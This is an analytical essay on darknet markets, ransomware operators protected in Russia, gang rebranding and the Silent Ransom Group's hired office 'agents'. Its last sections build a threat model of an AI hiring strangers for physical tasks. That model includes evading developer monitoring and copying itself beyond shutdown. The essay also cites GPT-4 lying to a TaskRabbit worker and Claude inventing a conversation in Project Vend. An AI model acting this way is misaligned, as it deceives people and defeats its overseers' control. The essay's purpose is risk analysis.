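| Archetyp | By mid-2020 | June 2025 | More than 5 years | Police |
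| Nemesis | By 2021 | 2024 | About 3 years | Police |
| Abacus | September 2021 | July 2025 | 3 years 10 months | Likely exit scam |

The best-known markets are well known partly because they lasted, so they are a poor guide to the typical new market. TRM Labs describes most new Western markets as low-effort projects, full of security flaws, whose operators want to make money quickly and disappear. UNODC also finds that smaller, short-lived markets have replaced a few dominant ones since Hydra's fall.

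Large markets can still fail suddenly. In July 2025 TRM Labs named DrugHub, TorZon and MGM Grand as possible successors to Abacus. DarkOwl's *The State of Darknet Marketplaces in 2025* reports that MGM Grand and another market, Elysium, disappeared in the middle of that year. UNODC lists TorZon, which opened in 2022, as the largest remaining market for Western customers.

Police also pursue small markets. BushidoToken's *UK Cybercrime Journal* (2026) reports that London's police learned of AEGIS Marketplace in June 2025 and infiltrated it. By March 2026 the market had only 30 active sellers and had handled an estimated 10,000 sales in ten months. Data from its server led officers to its administrators, sellers and customers.

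Many other markets can replace those that close. The security company DarkOwl collected listings from 53 markets between January and April 2026 (*What Darknet Markets Actually Look Like From the Inside*, 2026). Such counts miss illegal trade on ordinary messaging apps. Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace on Telegram, had processed at least $24 billion since 2022 by the time American authorities moved against it in September 2026, according to Reddick's *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (2026).

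Because sellers can easily move to another market, police have put more effort into arresting them, which stops their business on every market at once. Zorz (2026), in *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*, reports that police in 14 countries arrested 354 sellers and buyers between May 2025 and October 2026. Even if all 354 had been sellers, they would have equalled only about 11 per cent of the sellers on Archetyp alone.

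## Why named ransomware operators often stay free

Police can arrest hundreds of darknet sellers because many live in countries that cooperate on such cases, but the leaders of large ransomware gangs often live in Russia. In May 2025 German police named Vitaly Kovalev, a 36-year-old Russian, as Stern, the boss of Conti. In July 2026 *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* added him to the EU's sanctions list, listing his date of birth and the number of a flat in St Petersburg. There is still no public sign that Russia has arrested him.

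### What governments can do without an arrest

Naming a suspect tells banks, victims and foreign police whom to watch for, but it also warns the suspect. Prosecutors can instead keep charges secret and wait for him to travel, so a public announcement often means they don't expect to catch him soon.

An indictment is a formal accusation that can support an arrest warrant, but police can't enforce the warrant in another country. BleepingComputer reported that Germany also sought Kovalev through an Interpol red notice, which asks other countries to find someone and hold him for extradition. Each country decides whether to act on the notice. Russia's constitution bars the extradition of its citizens, so the notice has little force while Kovalev stays in Russia.

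Governments can sanction a ransomware operator without a trial. US sanctions block any property he has under US jurisdiction, according to a Federal Register notice (2019). The EU's cyber sanctions freeze assets and ban travel, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. An operator who keeps his money in Russia, or in cryptocurrency that he controls himself, may lose little directly. Sanctions affect his victims more, because a company that pays him a ransom may be breaking the law.

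A reward for information could persuade an associate to betray a suspect who is hiding or about to travel, but it helps little when police already know where he is and the local authorities won't arrest him.

### Yakubets and his father-in-law

In December 2019 the US government used all four measures against Maksim Yakubets, the leader of Evil Corp. This Russian group developed Dridex, malware that steals banking logins. The sanctions came with criminal charges and a reward of up to $5 million, according to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit.

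The reward was still on offer almost five years later. According to the UK government, Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned 16 members of the group on 1 October 2024. Britain also sanctioned Yakubets's father and his father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, whom the National Crime Agency describes as a former high-ranking official of the FSB, Russia's security service.

According to The Record, British, American and Australian police concluded that Benderskiy had used his "extensive influence" with the Russian state to protect the group, particularly after the 2019 charges. Yakubets also worked at a Russian company whose major investors included the son of a member of Russia's Security Council. The Insider reported that American investigators thought this connection had helped too.

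The National Crime Agency found that Russian intelligence services had also asked Yakubets's gang, Evil Corp, to carry out cyberattacks and espionage against NATO countries before 2019, according to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*. There is much less evidence of such work after that date. His family connections may therefore have protected him even when the gang was no longer working for the state, though the gang could have continued that work in secret.

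The 2019 measures did not stop everyone in Evil Corp. According to the security company CrowdStrike, one member, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, became a LockBit affiliate. A victim who would have refused to pay Evil Corp might have paid LockBit without knowing that some of the money would go to a member of a sanctioned gang. Ryzhenkov may have joined for that reason, or simply because he liked LockBit's software.

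### Tolerance with conditions

Few ransomware operators have family ties to the FSB. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant* (2021), the first in a series of reports on how the others stay free, described "spoken and unspoken agreements" between Russian officials and criminals. Some criminals work directly with the intelligence services, others have indirect links, and many rely on officials to leave them alone.

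Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0*, published in October 2025, argues that this tolerance has become more selective. The basic condition is still that operators don't attack Russia or other former Soviet states. Since May 2024, many ransomware programmes have also blocked attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. This suggests that operators worry about damaging the Russian government's relations with friendly countries.

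The researchers think that Russian cybercriminals most likely pay the security services for protection, and that the services may also ask them for stolen data or attacks. Messages from a senior Conti member called Professor implied that he either bribed officers of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, or worked as their informant. A user of the crime forum XSS argued that paying a share to the Russian authorities was still safer than working on American territory. Another user replied that the money would eventually run out and "your own will eat you to the bone".

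Russia does sometimes act against cybercriminals. In September 2024 American and European authorities moved against three money-laundering services that Sergey Ivanov ran, including the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced that it had detained nearly 100 people and seized roughly $16 million in roubles. That many arrests across several regions would take more than a week to organise, so the Russian authorities had probably been watching the business for some time and acted when foreign pressure made it inconvenient.

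In April 2025 Russian police arrested two founders of Aeza, a hosting company that criminals used, for allegedly hosting a drug market that served Russians. Aeza had also hosted part of a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign, but this did not protect the founders from arrest once they were linked to drug dealing in Russia.

Recorded Future's interpretation fits these cases, but it would be hard to disprove, because it treats inaction against a gang as a sign of protection and an arrest as a sign that protection was withdrawn. Russian police may also ignore attacks on American companies because the victims are far away and nobody in Russia has complained. Much of the evidence for deals with intelligence officers comes from criminals' own chats, where they may exaggerate their connections to impress colleagues. Recorded Future treats the cases as indications rather than proof.

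Russian agencies may also differ in how they treat ransomware operators. Some Conti members thought that the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware, while the ordinary police were on the Americans' side. Protection from one agency might not stop another from acting. Black Basta's members evidently did not feel safe from the police. When police arrested someone connected to REvil in November 2023, the members wiped the wallets and other data they had shared with him.

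### Stern and Tramp

Kovalev had faced sanctions since 2023, but officials then considered him only a senior member of the gang, according to SecurityWeek's *Alleged Conti, TrickBot Gang Leader Unmasked*. German police later identified him as the founder of Trickbot and the person who used the alias "Stern". The EU's 2026 listing includes "Stern" among his aliases but still describes him as a "senior figure", not the leader.

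The evidence that the FSB protects Kovalev is weaker than the evidence of his identity. It includes a message in Black Basta's leaked chats in which the programmer Chuck claimed that "Bentley", the leader of Trickbot, had links to the FSB. Recorded Future interprets this as a reference to Kovalev, but it lists Bentley as an alias of both Kovalev and Maksim Galochkin, another wanted Trickbot member. Kovalev is more likely because Chuck referred to a leader, but Chuck may also have been repeating gossip.

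Oleg Nefedov, whom German authorities accuse of founding and leading Black Basta, is also believed to be in Russia. In January 2026, Frankfurt prosecutors published an appeal for help in finding him, which is reproduced in *Former Conti member, now known as “Devman,” added to Interpol’s wanted list* (Dissent, 2026). They accuse him of forming a foreign criminal organisation and of a particularly serious case of extortion.

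Nefedov is reportedly the man Armenian police arrested in June 2024. If so, his country's protection didn't prevent that arrest, and he went free only because a court missed a deadline. Two other Black Basta suspects were easier to reach because they lived in Ukraine, where officials searched their homes, CyberScoop reported.

### REvil's trial in Russia

Even when Russia prosecuted suspected members of the ransomware gang REvil, it is not believed to have extradited any of them to the United States. In January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the FSB announced that it had raided 14 suspected members. Eight of them faced charges.

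A court tried the eight in two groups. Four received prison terms of four and a half to six years in October 2024, minus time already spent in custody, according to SecurityWeek. In June 2025 the other four, Andrey Bessonov, Mikhail Golovachuk, Roman Muromsky and Dmitry Korotayev, each received five years for financial fraud and computer crimes. The court released them immediately because they had served their time, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*.

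They had been in custody for only about 41 months. The explanation is probably that Russian law counts a day in pre-trial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary prison colony, which turns 41 months into just over five years. If the same rule applied to the first group, even the man with the six-year term could have been free by about autumn 2026. Recorded Future describes the REvil sentences as suspended, which doesn't match the reports of either verdict.

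Polish police arrested another member of the gang, the Ukrainian Yaroslav Vasinskyi, as he crossed into Poland in 2021, and he was in the United States a year later. In May 2024 an American court sentenced him to almost 14 years in prison and ordered him to repay $16 million (Jones, 2025). His sentence was about four times as long as the time Bessonov and his co-defendants spent in custody, but the charges were different, so the gap is only a rough measure of Russian leniency.

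### What a gang drops and keeps when it rebrands

An operator who is safe from arrest can still have a damaged brand. Victims may be afraid to pay a sanctioned gang, and affiliates may suspect that police are inside it. He can then close the leak site, retire the public handles and stop answering people he owes money. He keeps his savings, his programmers and his contacts among money launderers and access brokers. The programmers alter the ransomware and ransom note, someone sets up a new leak site, and the operator starts recruiting again.

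An operator who adopts a new name faces a difficult decision about whom to tell. Good affiliates are more likely to join if they know an experienced team is behind the new name, but police, victims' lawyers and unpaid former partners could use the same information. He might tell only people he already trusts, but his group would then grow slowly.

Investigators look for things that a gang keeps when it changes its name, such as its code. DarkSide closed in May 2021, and a programme called BlackMatter appeared that July. Fabian Wosar of Emsisoft found that BlackMatter's software used the same unusual encryption method as DarkSide's. Similar code is weaker evidence when the original has leaked, because anyone could have used it. Recorded Future counted 236 new ransomware variants between January and September 2025 and found that most came from leaked software such as LockBit's.

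Payments can also connect two gang names. Paganini reports in *Ukraine–Germany operation targets Black Basta, Russian leader wanted* that researchers who followed ransoms on the blockchain found a clear link between Black Basta and Conti. But two gangs could share a money launderer or an affiliate without sharing a leader. The best evidence is usually about people. In Black Basta's chats, former Conti members discuss their old jobs, which a shared money launderer would not explain.

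BlackMatter closed in November 2021, around when ALPHV appeared. In April 2022, the FBI said that many of ALPHV's developers and money launderers had links to DarkSide and BlackMatter. This shows that some staff carried on, but not that the same person was always in charge.

| Earlier name | Later name | Main public evidence | How firm the link is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GandCrab | REvil | German police name the same man as head of both | Fairly firm, but untested in court |
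| Conti | Black Basta | Chats, payments and police accusations | Firm for Tramp's team, which was only part of Conti |
| DarkSide | BlackMatter | The same unusual encryption method | Fairly firm |
| BlackMatter | ALPHV | The FBI's links between staff | Firm for some staff, uncertain for the leadership |
| Black Basta | Devman | Dissent's identification of Nefedov | Tentative |

Researchers have also traced the gangs Royal and Silent Ransom Group to former Conti teams. Some of the evidence is private intelligence, so outsiders can't easily check it.

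In April 2026, German police named Daniil Shchukin, a Russian, as the alleged head of GandCrab and REvil. A speaker at a hacker conference in Germany had already named him in 2023, according to Krebs on Security's *Germany Doxes “UNKN,” Head of RU Ransomware Gangs REvil, GandCrab* (2026). Photographs from 2023 show a young man at a birthday party in Krasnodar, in southern Russia, wearing what looks like the same expensive watch as in the police pictures.

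### How many new names are really new

The number of ransomware brands has grown quickly, according to Check Point Research's counts of leak sites. The late 2025 figures are from its report *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025*.

| Quarter | Active brands | Victims listed | Ten largest brands' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | More than 85 | 1,592 | Not given |
| January to March 2026 | 71 | 2,122 | 71% |
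| April to June 2026 | 91 | 2,139 | 58% |
| July to September 2026 | 117 | 2,830 | 49% |

(Check Point Research first reported 93 brands for the second quarter of 2026 and later gave 91.)

Turnover among ransomware brands is higher than the totals alone show. Pogorelec reports that 51 of the 117 brands active in the third quarter had posted no victims in the second. The other 66 were active in both quarters, so 25 of the second quarter's 91 brands (about 27%) posted no victims in the third. Their operators may have rebranded, joined another programme, given up or just been temporarily inactive.

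Nobody knows how many of the new brands belong to experienced gangs. Some certainly belong to less capable people. A group called Babuk 2.0 took an older gang's name in January 2025 and listed 64 victims, but 56 had already appeared on the sites of FunkSec, RansomHub or LockBit. Orova, which appeared in July 2026, listed 35 victims in August and two in September.

Beginners make rebranding harder, because affiliates can't easily tell a veteran under a new name from a swindler. Some programmes now ask new affiliates to leave a deposit of about $5,000 on a forum. In August 2025, a member of the ransomware group Chaos complained that reputation on the forum RAMP had come to depend on deposits rather than on what a person had done. An operator with money can pay a deposit the day he rebrands, but it doesn't replace a record of years of paid commissions and working decryption tools, which he can't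 mention without revealing who he is.

### Leaving the safe haven

Living in Russia protects a criminal only while he stays there. The access broker Volkov, for example, was arrested in Rome. It also does not protect partners in other countries. In 2026 Spanish and German police arrested three people over the KillSec ransomware, including a suspected operator aged 16.

A travel ban therefore restricts a rich operator, but he may still be able to visit some countries. One researcher claims that Conti members took private flights to Dubai with a member of the Russian parliament, whom Recorded Future suspects of protecting them. If the flights took place, some members felt safe in at least one country besides Russia.

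Even a cybercriminal imprisoned abroad may be released early if Russia wants him back. In August 2024 the United States released two Russian hackers, Roman Seleznev and Vladislav Klyushin, in a prisoner exchange. Seleznev was the son of a member of parliament, and Klyushin ran a company with Kremlin contracts. Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty to laundering billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, went home in February 2025, and Russia then dropped its own case against him. These are only three cases, and Seleznev and Klyushin had unusually good connections, so an ordinary affiliate in an American prison probably can't expect the same help.

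### Victims who refuse to pay

Governments have more influence over victims than over an operator in Russia, and fewer victims now pay. Chainalysis put the share of victims who paid in 2025 at 28 per cent, a record low, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Check Point Research puts it at about 23 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, compared with 85 per cent in 2019.

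Ransom payments have fallen partly because paying carries legal risk. Chainalysis attributes the decline to closer scrutiny by regulators and companies' improved ability to recover from attacks. In August 2024, the ransomware gang Hunters International announced on its leak site that payments had fallen sharply, and complained that it had no chance of earning money if the authorities did not authorise a ransom. The gang may have preferred to blame governments for its own poor results, but it then stopped encrypting files and only stole data.

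Victims also have less reason to believe a gang's promises. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), by Coveware, a firm that helps companies respond to extortion, describes a June 2026 attack on Klue, which held data belonging to many businesses. Someone reportedly paid to have the stolen data deleted, but a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of it and the victims' names. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15 per cent of Coveware's clients paid when attackers threatened to publish stolen data but had not encrypted anything.

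A leak can cost a gang money even if it leads to no arrests. Silent Ransom Group extorted law firms by threatening to publish clients' confidential records. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the group's leaked chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their attacks secret. The next law firm therefore has good reason to doubt that paying will buy silence. Payment rates still rose slightly in that quarter, although nearly 80 per cent of Coveware's cases ended without a payment.

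The gangs' total income has held up better than their success rate. Chainalysis traced $1.25 billion in payments for 2023 and $892 million for 2024. Income in 2025 was roughly the same as in 2024. Chainalysis has found about $820 million for 2025 so far, 8 per cent less than for 2024, but expects the total to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments. Its 2024 figure rose in the same way, from a first estimate of $813 million.

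Gangs claimed 50 per cent more attacks in 2025, so the average income from each claimed attack fell by about a third. An operator in Russia can therefore lose money because of sanctions and distrust even if he never risks arrest. He can try to make up the difference by attacking more or larger companies. The median payment in Chainalysis' data rose from $12,738 to $59,565 in a year.

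## Hired strangers, and what an AI recruiter could expect

The Silent Ransom Group steals confidential files from American law firms and demands money to keep them secret. Its members stay in Russia to avoid arrest, so they hired people who could walk into an office in New York. In early October 2026 someone published thousands of the gang's internal messages on a darknet site. The messages, dated August 2025 to September 2026, describe how the gang found these helpers, whom it called "agents", and how often they let it down.

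An AI system that needed something done in the physical world could face a similar problem, since it has no body and might have no contacts in the right city. The gang's experience is a useful guide to what such a system could expect from strangers, though the comparison fails in some important ways.

### How the gang found its agents

*Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that the gang bought Telegram advertisements for ordinary-looking jobs such as nightclub promotion, courier work and security. The advertisements were apparently aimed at Russian speakers. A roster listed recruits by number and city, and one entry described a 17-year-old as ready to work but under age.

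Some recruits first received paid test assignments. A test can show that a recruit turns up and follows instructions, but it reveals little about how he will behave when a receptionist asks who he is. Some recruits took money and disappeared, and others backed out at an office entrance. In February 2026 the gang's apparent leader estimated that only one recruit in ten was usable. He called this the "conversion" rate, a term from sales, and another member compared the process to a conveyor belt.

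The estimate is rough, because the leader may have been guessing and a "usable" recruit could be anyone from a person who answered messages to one who came back with stolen files. But he was talking to colleagues who knew the business, and he had no obvious reason to make his own operation look worse than it was.

It is unclear how much the recruits understood. One member suggested explaining the whole scheme only "to those who we trust fully". Months before the leak, Allan Liska of Recorded Future, an outside observer, had guessed that the visitors were freelancers who did not necessarily know they were committing a crime. "They may be suspicious, but you know, they need the money," he told CyberScoop in *FBI warns US-based law firms to be on the lookout for cybercrime*. Anyone hired to pose as a technician and plug a drive into a lawyer's computer must at least suspect that something is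 wrong, which may be why some recruits turned back at the door.

The leaders discussed tracking the agents in case they stole from the gang or went to the FBI. Members also proposed a "punishment" group to intimidate agents and people accused of cheating, and debated whether it should carry real or fake weapons. Martin found no sign that the gang carried out the punishment plans. The idea also had a practical weakness, because a gang in Russia would probably have had to hire another stranger to intimidate an agent in Chicago.

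### What outside evidence confirms

The FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026), an alert issued on 26 May, described the office visits more than four months before the leak. The gang phones an employee, pretending to be from the company's IT department, and tries to get remote access to the employee's computer. If that fails, it sends someone to the office who says they need to back up the computer and copies data to a USB drive. The alert does not cover how the gang recruits, pays or manages these visitors.

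*Keyboard to crowbar* (2026), a summary of press reports by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes two visits to law firms. In April a caller told an executive at a New Jersey firm that a virus was spreading and someone needed to see his computer in person. A man claiming to be from IT arrived the next day but fled when challenged. At another firm, a visitor who spoke Russian reportedly wore smart glasses, apparently so that the gang could watch. A caller pretending to be from FedEx lured a lawyer away from his desk, but the firm's security software blocked the visitor's USB device.

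In the leaked chats, a member also suggests buying smart glasses for an agent. The match is encouraging, but the press reports came first, so a forger could have copied the detail. The payment records are better evidence. Chainalysis tied cryptocurrency addresses in the archive to known extortions by the gang, though it said it could not vouch for everything else. Check Point's researchers also qualified their analysis with the words "if authentic", as Palmer (2026) reports in *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings*. (Luna Moth is another name for the same gang.)

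| What the leaked chats describe | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| Sending people into law firms' offices | FBI alert and press reports |
| Extorting money from victims | Chainalysis's match with known extortions |
| Recruiting through Telegram job adverts | None specific to this gang |
| One usable recruit in ten | None |
| About $200 million in settlements | None for the total |
| Kidnapping executives | None, and nothing in the chats shows that it happened |
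| Recruiting American sailors to spy on nuclear submarines | None. Members began collecting information about naval bases, but nothing in the chats shows that they recruited anyone |

The total for settlements deserves particular caution. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) puts it at $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, or about $7.7 million each. Coveware's clients who paid any kind of ransom in the third quarter of 2026 paid an average of just over $1 million. The total would also be almost a quarter of the $900 million in ransomware payments that Chainalysis expects to find for 2025. Large law firms may well pay more than other victims because they hold their clients' secrets, but the gang could also have recorded sums that it never received.

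The visits had mixed results. In one leaked negotiation, a law firm's representative said it knew that someone had entered its New York office and copied files to a flash drive. Its executives had authorised $1 million to settle. But in *Seeking Counsel*, Google security researchers Reams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) could not formally attribute the office intrusions they examined to the gang, partly because no extortion attempt followed, though they judged a connection likely. If they are right, some visitors probably left without anything worth selling.

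Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who gave no motive. The archive includes ransom negotiations and conversations among the leaders, which someone hired through a courier advert is unlikely to have seen, so the leak is poor evidence that the hired strangers betrayed the gang. A core member, a hacker or the police could have copied the messages, as with Black Basta's chats. The name of one chat channel suggests that an agent was caught in Chicago, but no public evidence connects that person to the leak.

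### Forty-five people who know something

Unreliable recruits also make a secret harder to keep. If only one recruit in ten is usable, a gang has to recruit about 50 people to get five agents. The other 45 still know something, such as the wording of an advert, a Telegram account or the address of a law firm. Suppose each of them independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or about 36 per cent.

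| Usable recruits | People recruited to get five | Others who know something | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 5 | 5% |
| 1 in 5 | 25 | 20 | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 50 | 45 | 36% |
| 1 in 20 | 100 | 95 | 62% |

The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With 45 people, a 0.1 per cent chance each gives a 4 per cent chance that at least one comes forward, while a 5 per cent chance each gives 90 per cent. The recruits' decisions are also unlikely to be independent. News of an FBI warning could prompt several to come forward at once, and fear of prosecution could keep them all quiet.

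A report must also reach someone who understands it. If only one report in four did, the 36 per cent would fall to about 11 per cent. Gary Alford was a federal investigator and had the right name for Silk Road's operator, but it still took three months for anyone to act on his tip. A former courier with a strange story about a law firm might easily get less attention.

Even a report that police take seriously may not threaten the people in charge. A rejected recruit can describe an advert and hand over his messages, but he probably can't say who in Russia wrote them. The agents who did the work are in much more danger, because they showed their faces in buildings with cameras, and the FBI has asked victims for surveillance video and photographs of the visitors.

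This helps explain why a gang might accept such a low success rate. If each recruit cost $2,000 in pay, travel and forged documents (a made-up figure), each usable recruit would cost $20,000. That is 2 per cent of the $1 million that one firm was prepared to pay.

### Employers that recruits never meet

Other organisations also hide behind job offers. In 2026, the United States and its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that Chinese military intelligence was using cover companies on job platforms to get sensitive information from foreigners (Alecci, 2026, *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*). Antipov (2026) reports in *Telegram, деньги, шпионаж. Как выглядит рынок найма для теневых операций* that unknown people circulated offers to commit violent crimes, disguised as easily available work. Martin compares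 the Silent Ransom Group's agents to the disposable recruits of Russian and Iranian intelligence.

In such schemes a recruit may not know whether he works for a gang, a government or a real courier company, or whether he works for a person at all. An AI system that can write convincing messages and send payments could probably place the same kind of advert, and applicants would have little reason to wonder who was answering them.

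The idea that an AI would act through hired people is older than today's models. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligent system that orders biological materials from commercial laboratories by email. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get at least one person it finds online to mix them. The helper doesn't need to be loyal or understand the plan. But the thought experiment assumes an AI capable enough to design something that works after one stranger follows simple instructions.

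OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes an actual test on a much smaller scale. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had GPT-4 ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and he gave it the answer. A researcher carried out GPT-4's commands in the browser, so the model was not acting alone. The test shows that a brief lie can satisfy a suspicious worker when the task is tiny and looks legal, but it is weak evidence of whether he would have entered an office under a false name.

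In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the model could request physical work, such as restocking, from Andon Labs' staff for an hourly fee. It once invented a conversation about restocking with an employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it responded with annoyance and threatened to look for another supplier.

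The helpers in that experiment were cooperative people who knew they were dealing with an AI, so it can't show how hired strangers would behave. It does show that the employer can be the unreliable one. Newer models are far more capable and would probably avoid that particular mistake. Still, a recruit who receives confused instructions has another reason to quit or to tell someone about the instructions.

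### Do small tasks need loyalty?

One view is that an AI relying on hired strangers would soon fail. With only one recruit in ten usable, it would spend much of its effort on people who vanish, and some of them might talk. It would also have trouble checking what its helpers had done, as Ross Ulbricht did when he paid for murders that never happened. If it paid in advance, a recruit could disappear with the money, and if it paid afterwards, he would have to trust an employer he couldn't identify. An AI would have few of the forum records, deposits and personal ties that criminals use as substitutes for trust.

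The opposite view is that loyalty matters only when a helper knows something worth betraying. A courier doesn't need to believe in what he delivers. The programmer Zulas probably built part of the Trickbot malware for Conti while thinking that it analysed advertisements, and his ignorance didn't make the code less useful.

The Silent Ransom Group also simplified the work of its own staff. According to Palmer's account of the leaked files, one person on a call kept the victim calm, following a script that included what to say to suspicious victims, while a second operated the remote-access software. Dividing the work reduces the skill each person needs, but both people presumably knew they were robbing someone.

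Much depends on whether each part of a plan would look ordinary to the person doing it. The law-firm visits would not, because the visitor has to lie to a receptionist and connect a drive to someone else's computer. If the gang tells him little, he has less to reveal later, but he is also more likely to panic when someone asks an unexpected question. Writing code or delivering an envelope is easier to disguise.

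A plan's chance of success also depends on whether the recruiter notices a failure in time to hire someone else. Suppose a plan needs five tasks and each recruit has a 10 per cent chance of doing his task properly. With one recruit per task, the plan succeeds once in 100,000 attempts (0.1⁵). If the recruiter can detect each failure and keep hiring replacements, it needs an average of 50 recruits and should eventually succeed. Without replacements, even recruits who are 90 per cent reliable would complete all five tasks only 59 per cent of the time.

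Helpers are easiest to replace when a failure does little damage and nobody else notices it. If a courier keeps an envelope, the recruiter loses only that envelope. But after the man fled from the New Jersey law firm, the firm knew someone was trying to get in, so the next visitor would have had a harder job. The model also depends on the recruiter being able to tell good work from bad, which is difficult when its only evidence is a photograph or a message from the helper.

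So the second view is probably right about routine errands and remote work, but much weaker for tasks that require a person to lie, trespass or take a serious personal risk. A dangerous plan might need only errands, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. But if one step would alarm an ordinary person, the recruiter would need someone it could trust to do it.

### What an AI would do differently

An AI could hold thousands of recruiting conversations at once. The gang's members had to spend time on nine unsuitable people for every useful one, while an AI might screen applicants for very little money. It might also learn from the conversations which applicants tend to drop out. But better screening usually means talking to more people, and every rejected applicant keeps a copy of the messages.

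The recruiter's own records could be a larger risk. Conti's chats leaked from a server that the gang ran itself. An AI model often runs on computers that belong to its developer or a cloud company, which may log what the model writes and check it for misuse. That company could stop the recruiting if it noticed. Monitoring can miss things, though, and it wouldn't cover a model running on a criminal's own computers.

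One informant out of 45 might also do far more harm to an AI than to a gang in Russia. The operators of the Silent Ransom Group could ignore a report to the FBI because they were out of its reach. If a developer learned that its model was hiring people for a secret purpose, it could shut down that copy the same day and change the model. This difference disappears if the AI has copied itself to computers that neither its developer nor the police can reach, or if whoever controls the computers wants the plan to succeed.

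Police would also lose one of their usual methods, which is to offer an arrested low-level criminal a lighter sentence for helping to convict his boss. Someone recruited by an AI could still hand over his messages and payment details, but these would lead to a computer account, and investigators would have to work out whether a person was behind it.

### How far the criminal record carries over

Most of the groups in the public record are there because something went wrong. This selection bias can make online groups in general look more careless than they are. Suppose half of all gangs are careful and have a 10 per cent chance of exposure, while the other half are careless and have a 60 per cent chance. Of every 100 gangs, five careful ones and 30 careless ones would be exposed. Anyone who studied only those 35 would conclude that 86 per cent of gangs were careless, though the true figure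 is 50 per cent.

The bias doesn't affect all the evidence equally. The leader of the Silent Ransom Group made his one-in-ten estimate while the business was running, months before anyone published it, so he wasn't explaining a failure after the fact. But a gang that recruits more selectively, or keeps no written record of its recruiting, might have a much better rate that outsiders never learn about.

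Exposure also did not stop the Silent Ransom Group. The FBI had warned law firms about it exactly a year before the May 2026 alert, according to CyberScoop. In June the security company Resecurity said it had downloaded more than 1.6 million files from sites it linked to the gang, and that the sites were still accessible, according to OCCRP's *FBI Warns Cyber Extortion Group Is Targeting Law Firms*. The leaked messages continue until September.

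The leak did not end attacks on law firms either. In late October Coveware predicted that most of the 100 largest American law firms would be affected before the campaign wound down, though it admitted it was trying to frighten them into taking precautions. On 12 November Law360 Pulse's *Hacker Group Targeting Law Firms Returns With New Tricks* reported that a group that had attacked law firms since at least 2023 had returned with a new method. The description fits the Silent Ransom Group, which the FBI says has consistently targeted law firms since spring 2023.

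An AI's helpers might also be unreliable, and some might be caught, but this might not prevent the harm. A single informant is a greater threat to a plan that needs years of secrecy than to one that takes an afternoon, which may be over before anyone reads the informant's report. Reams and colleagues found that many of the gang's remote attacks went from first contact to an extortion demand within one working day.

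The record is least helpful on people who work for something other than money. The Silent Ransom Group used hired strangers only in peripheral roles. It is a closed group that grew out of Conti, so its core members may have known each other for years. Relatives and old friends have reasons to stay loyal that strangers hired through a Telegram advert lack. An AI has no relatives, but it could hire a gang whose members already trust each other.

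An AI recruiter might also find people who want to help it. When OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Nobody had recruited these users, and complaining to a company is very different from breaking the law. But they acted without pay for a model they cared about, so the dropout rate among strangers who answered a courier advert is a poor guide to what such people might do.

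People can also betray a group because of their beliefs, as Danylo did when he published Conti's files over the war. A volunteer who thinks he is helping a good cause may be harder to bribe than a hired courier, but he may also be quicker to go to the police if he learns that the AI lied to him about the cause.
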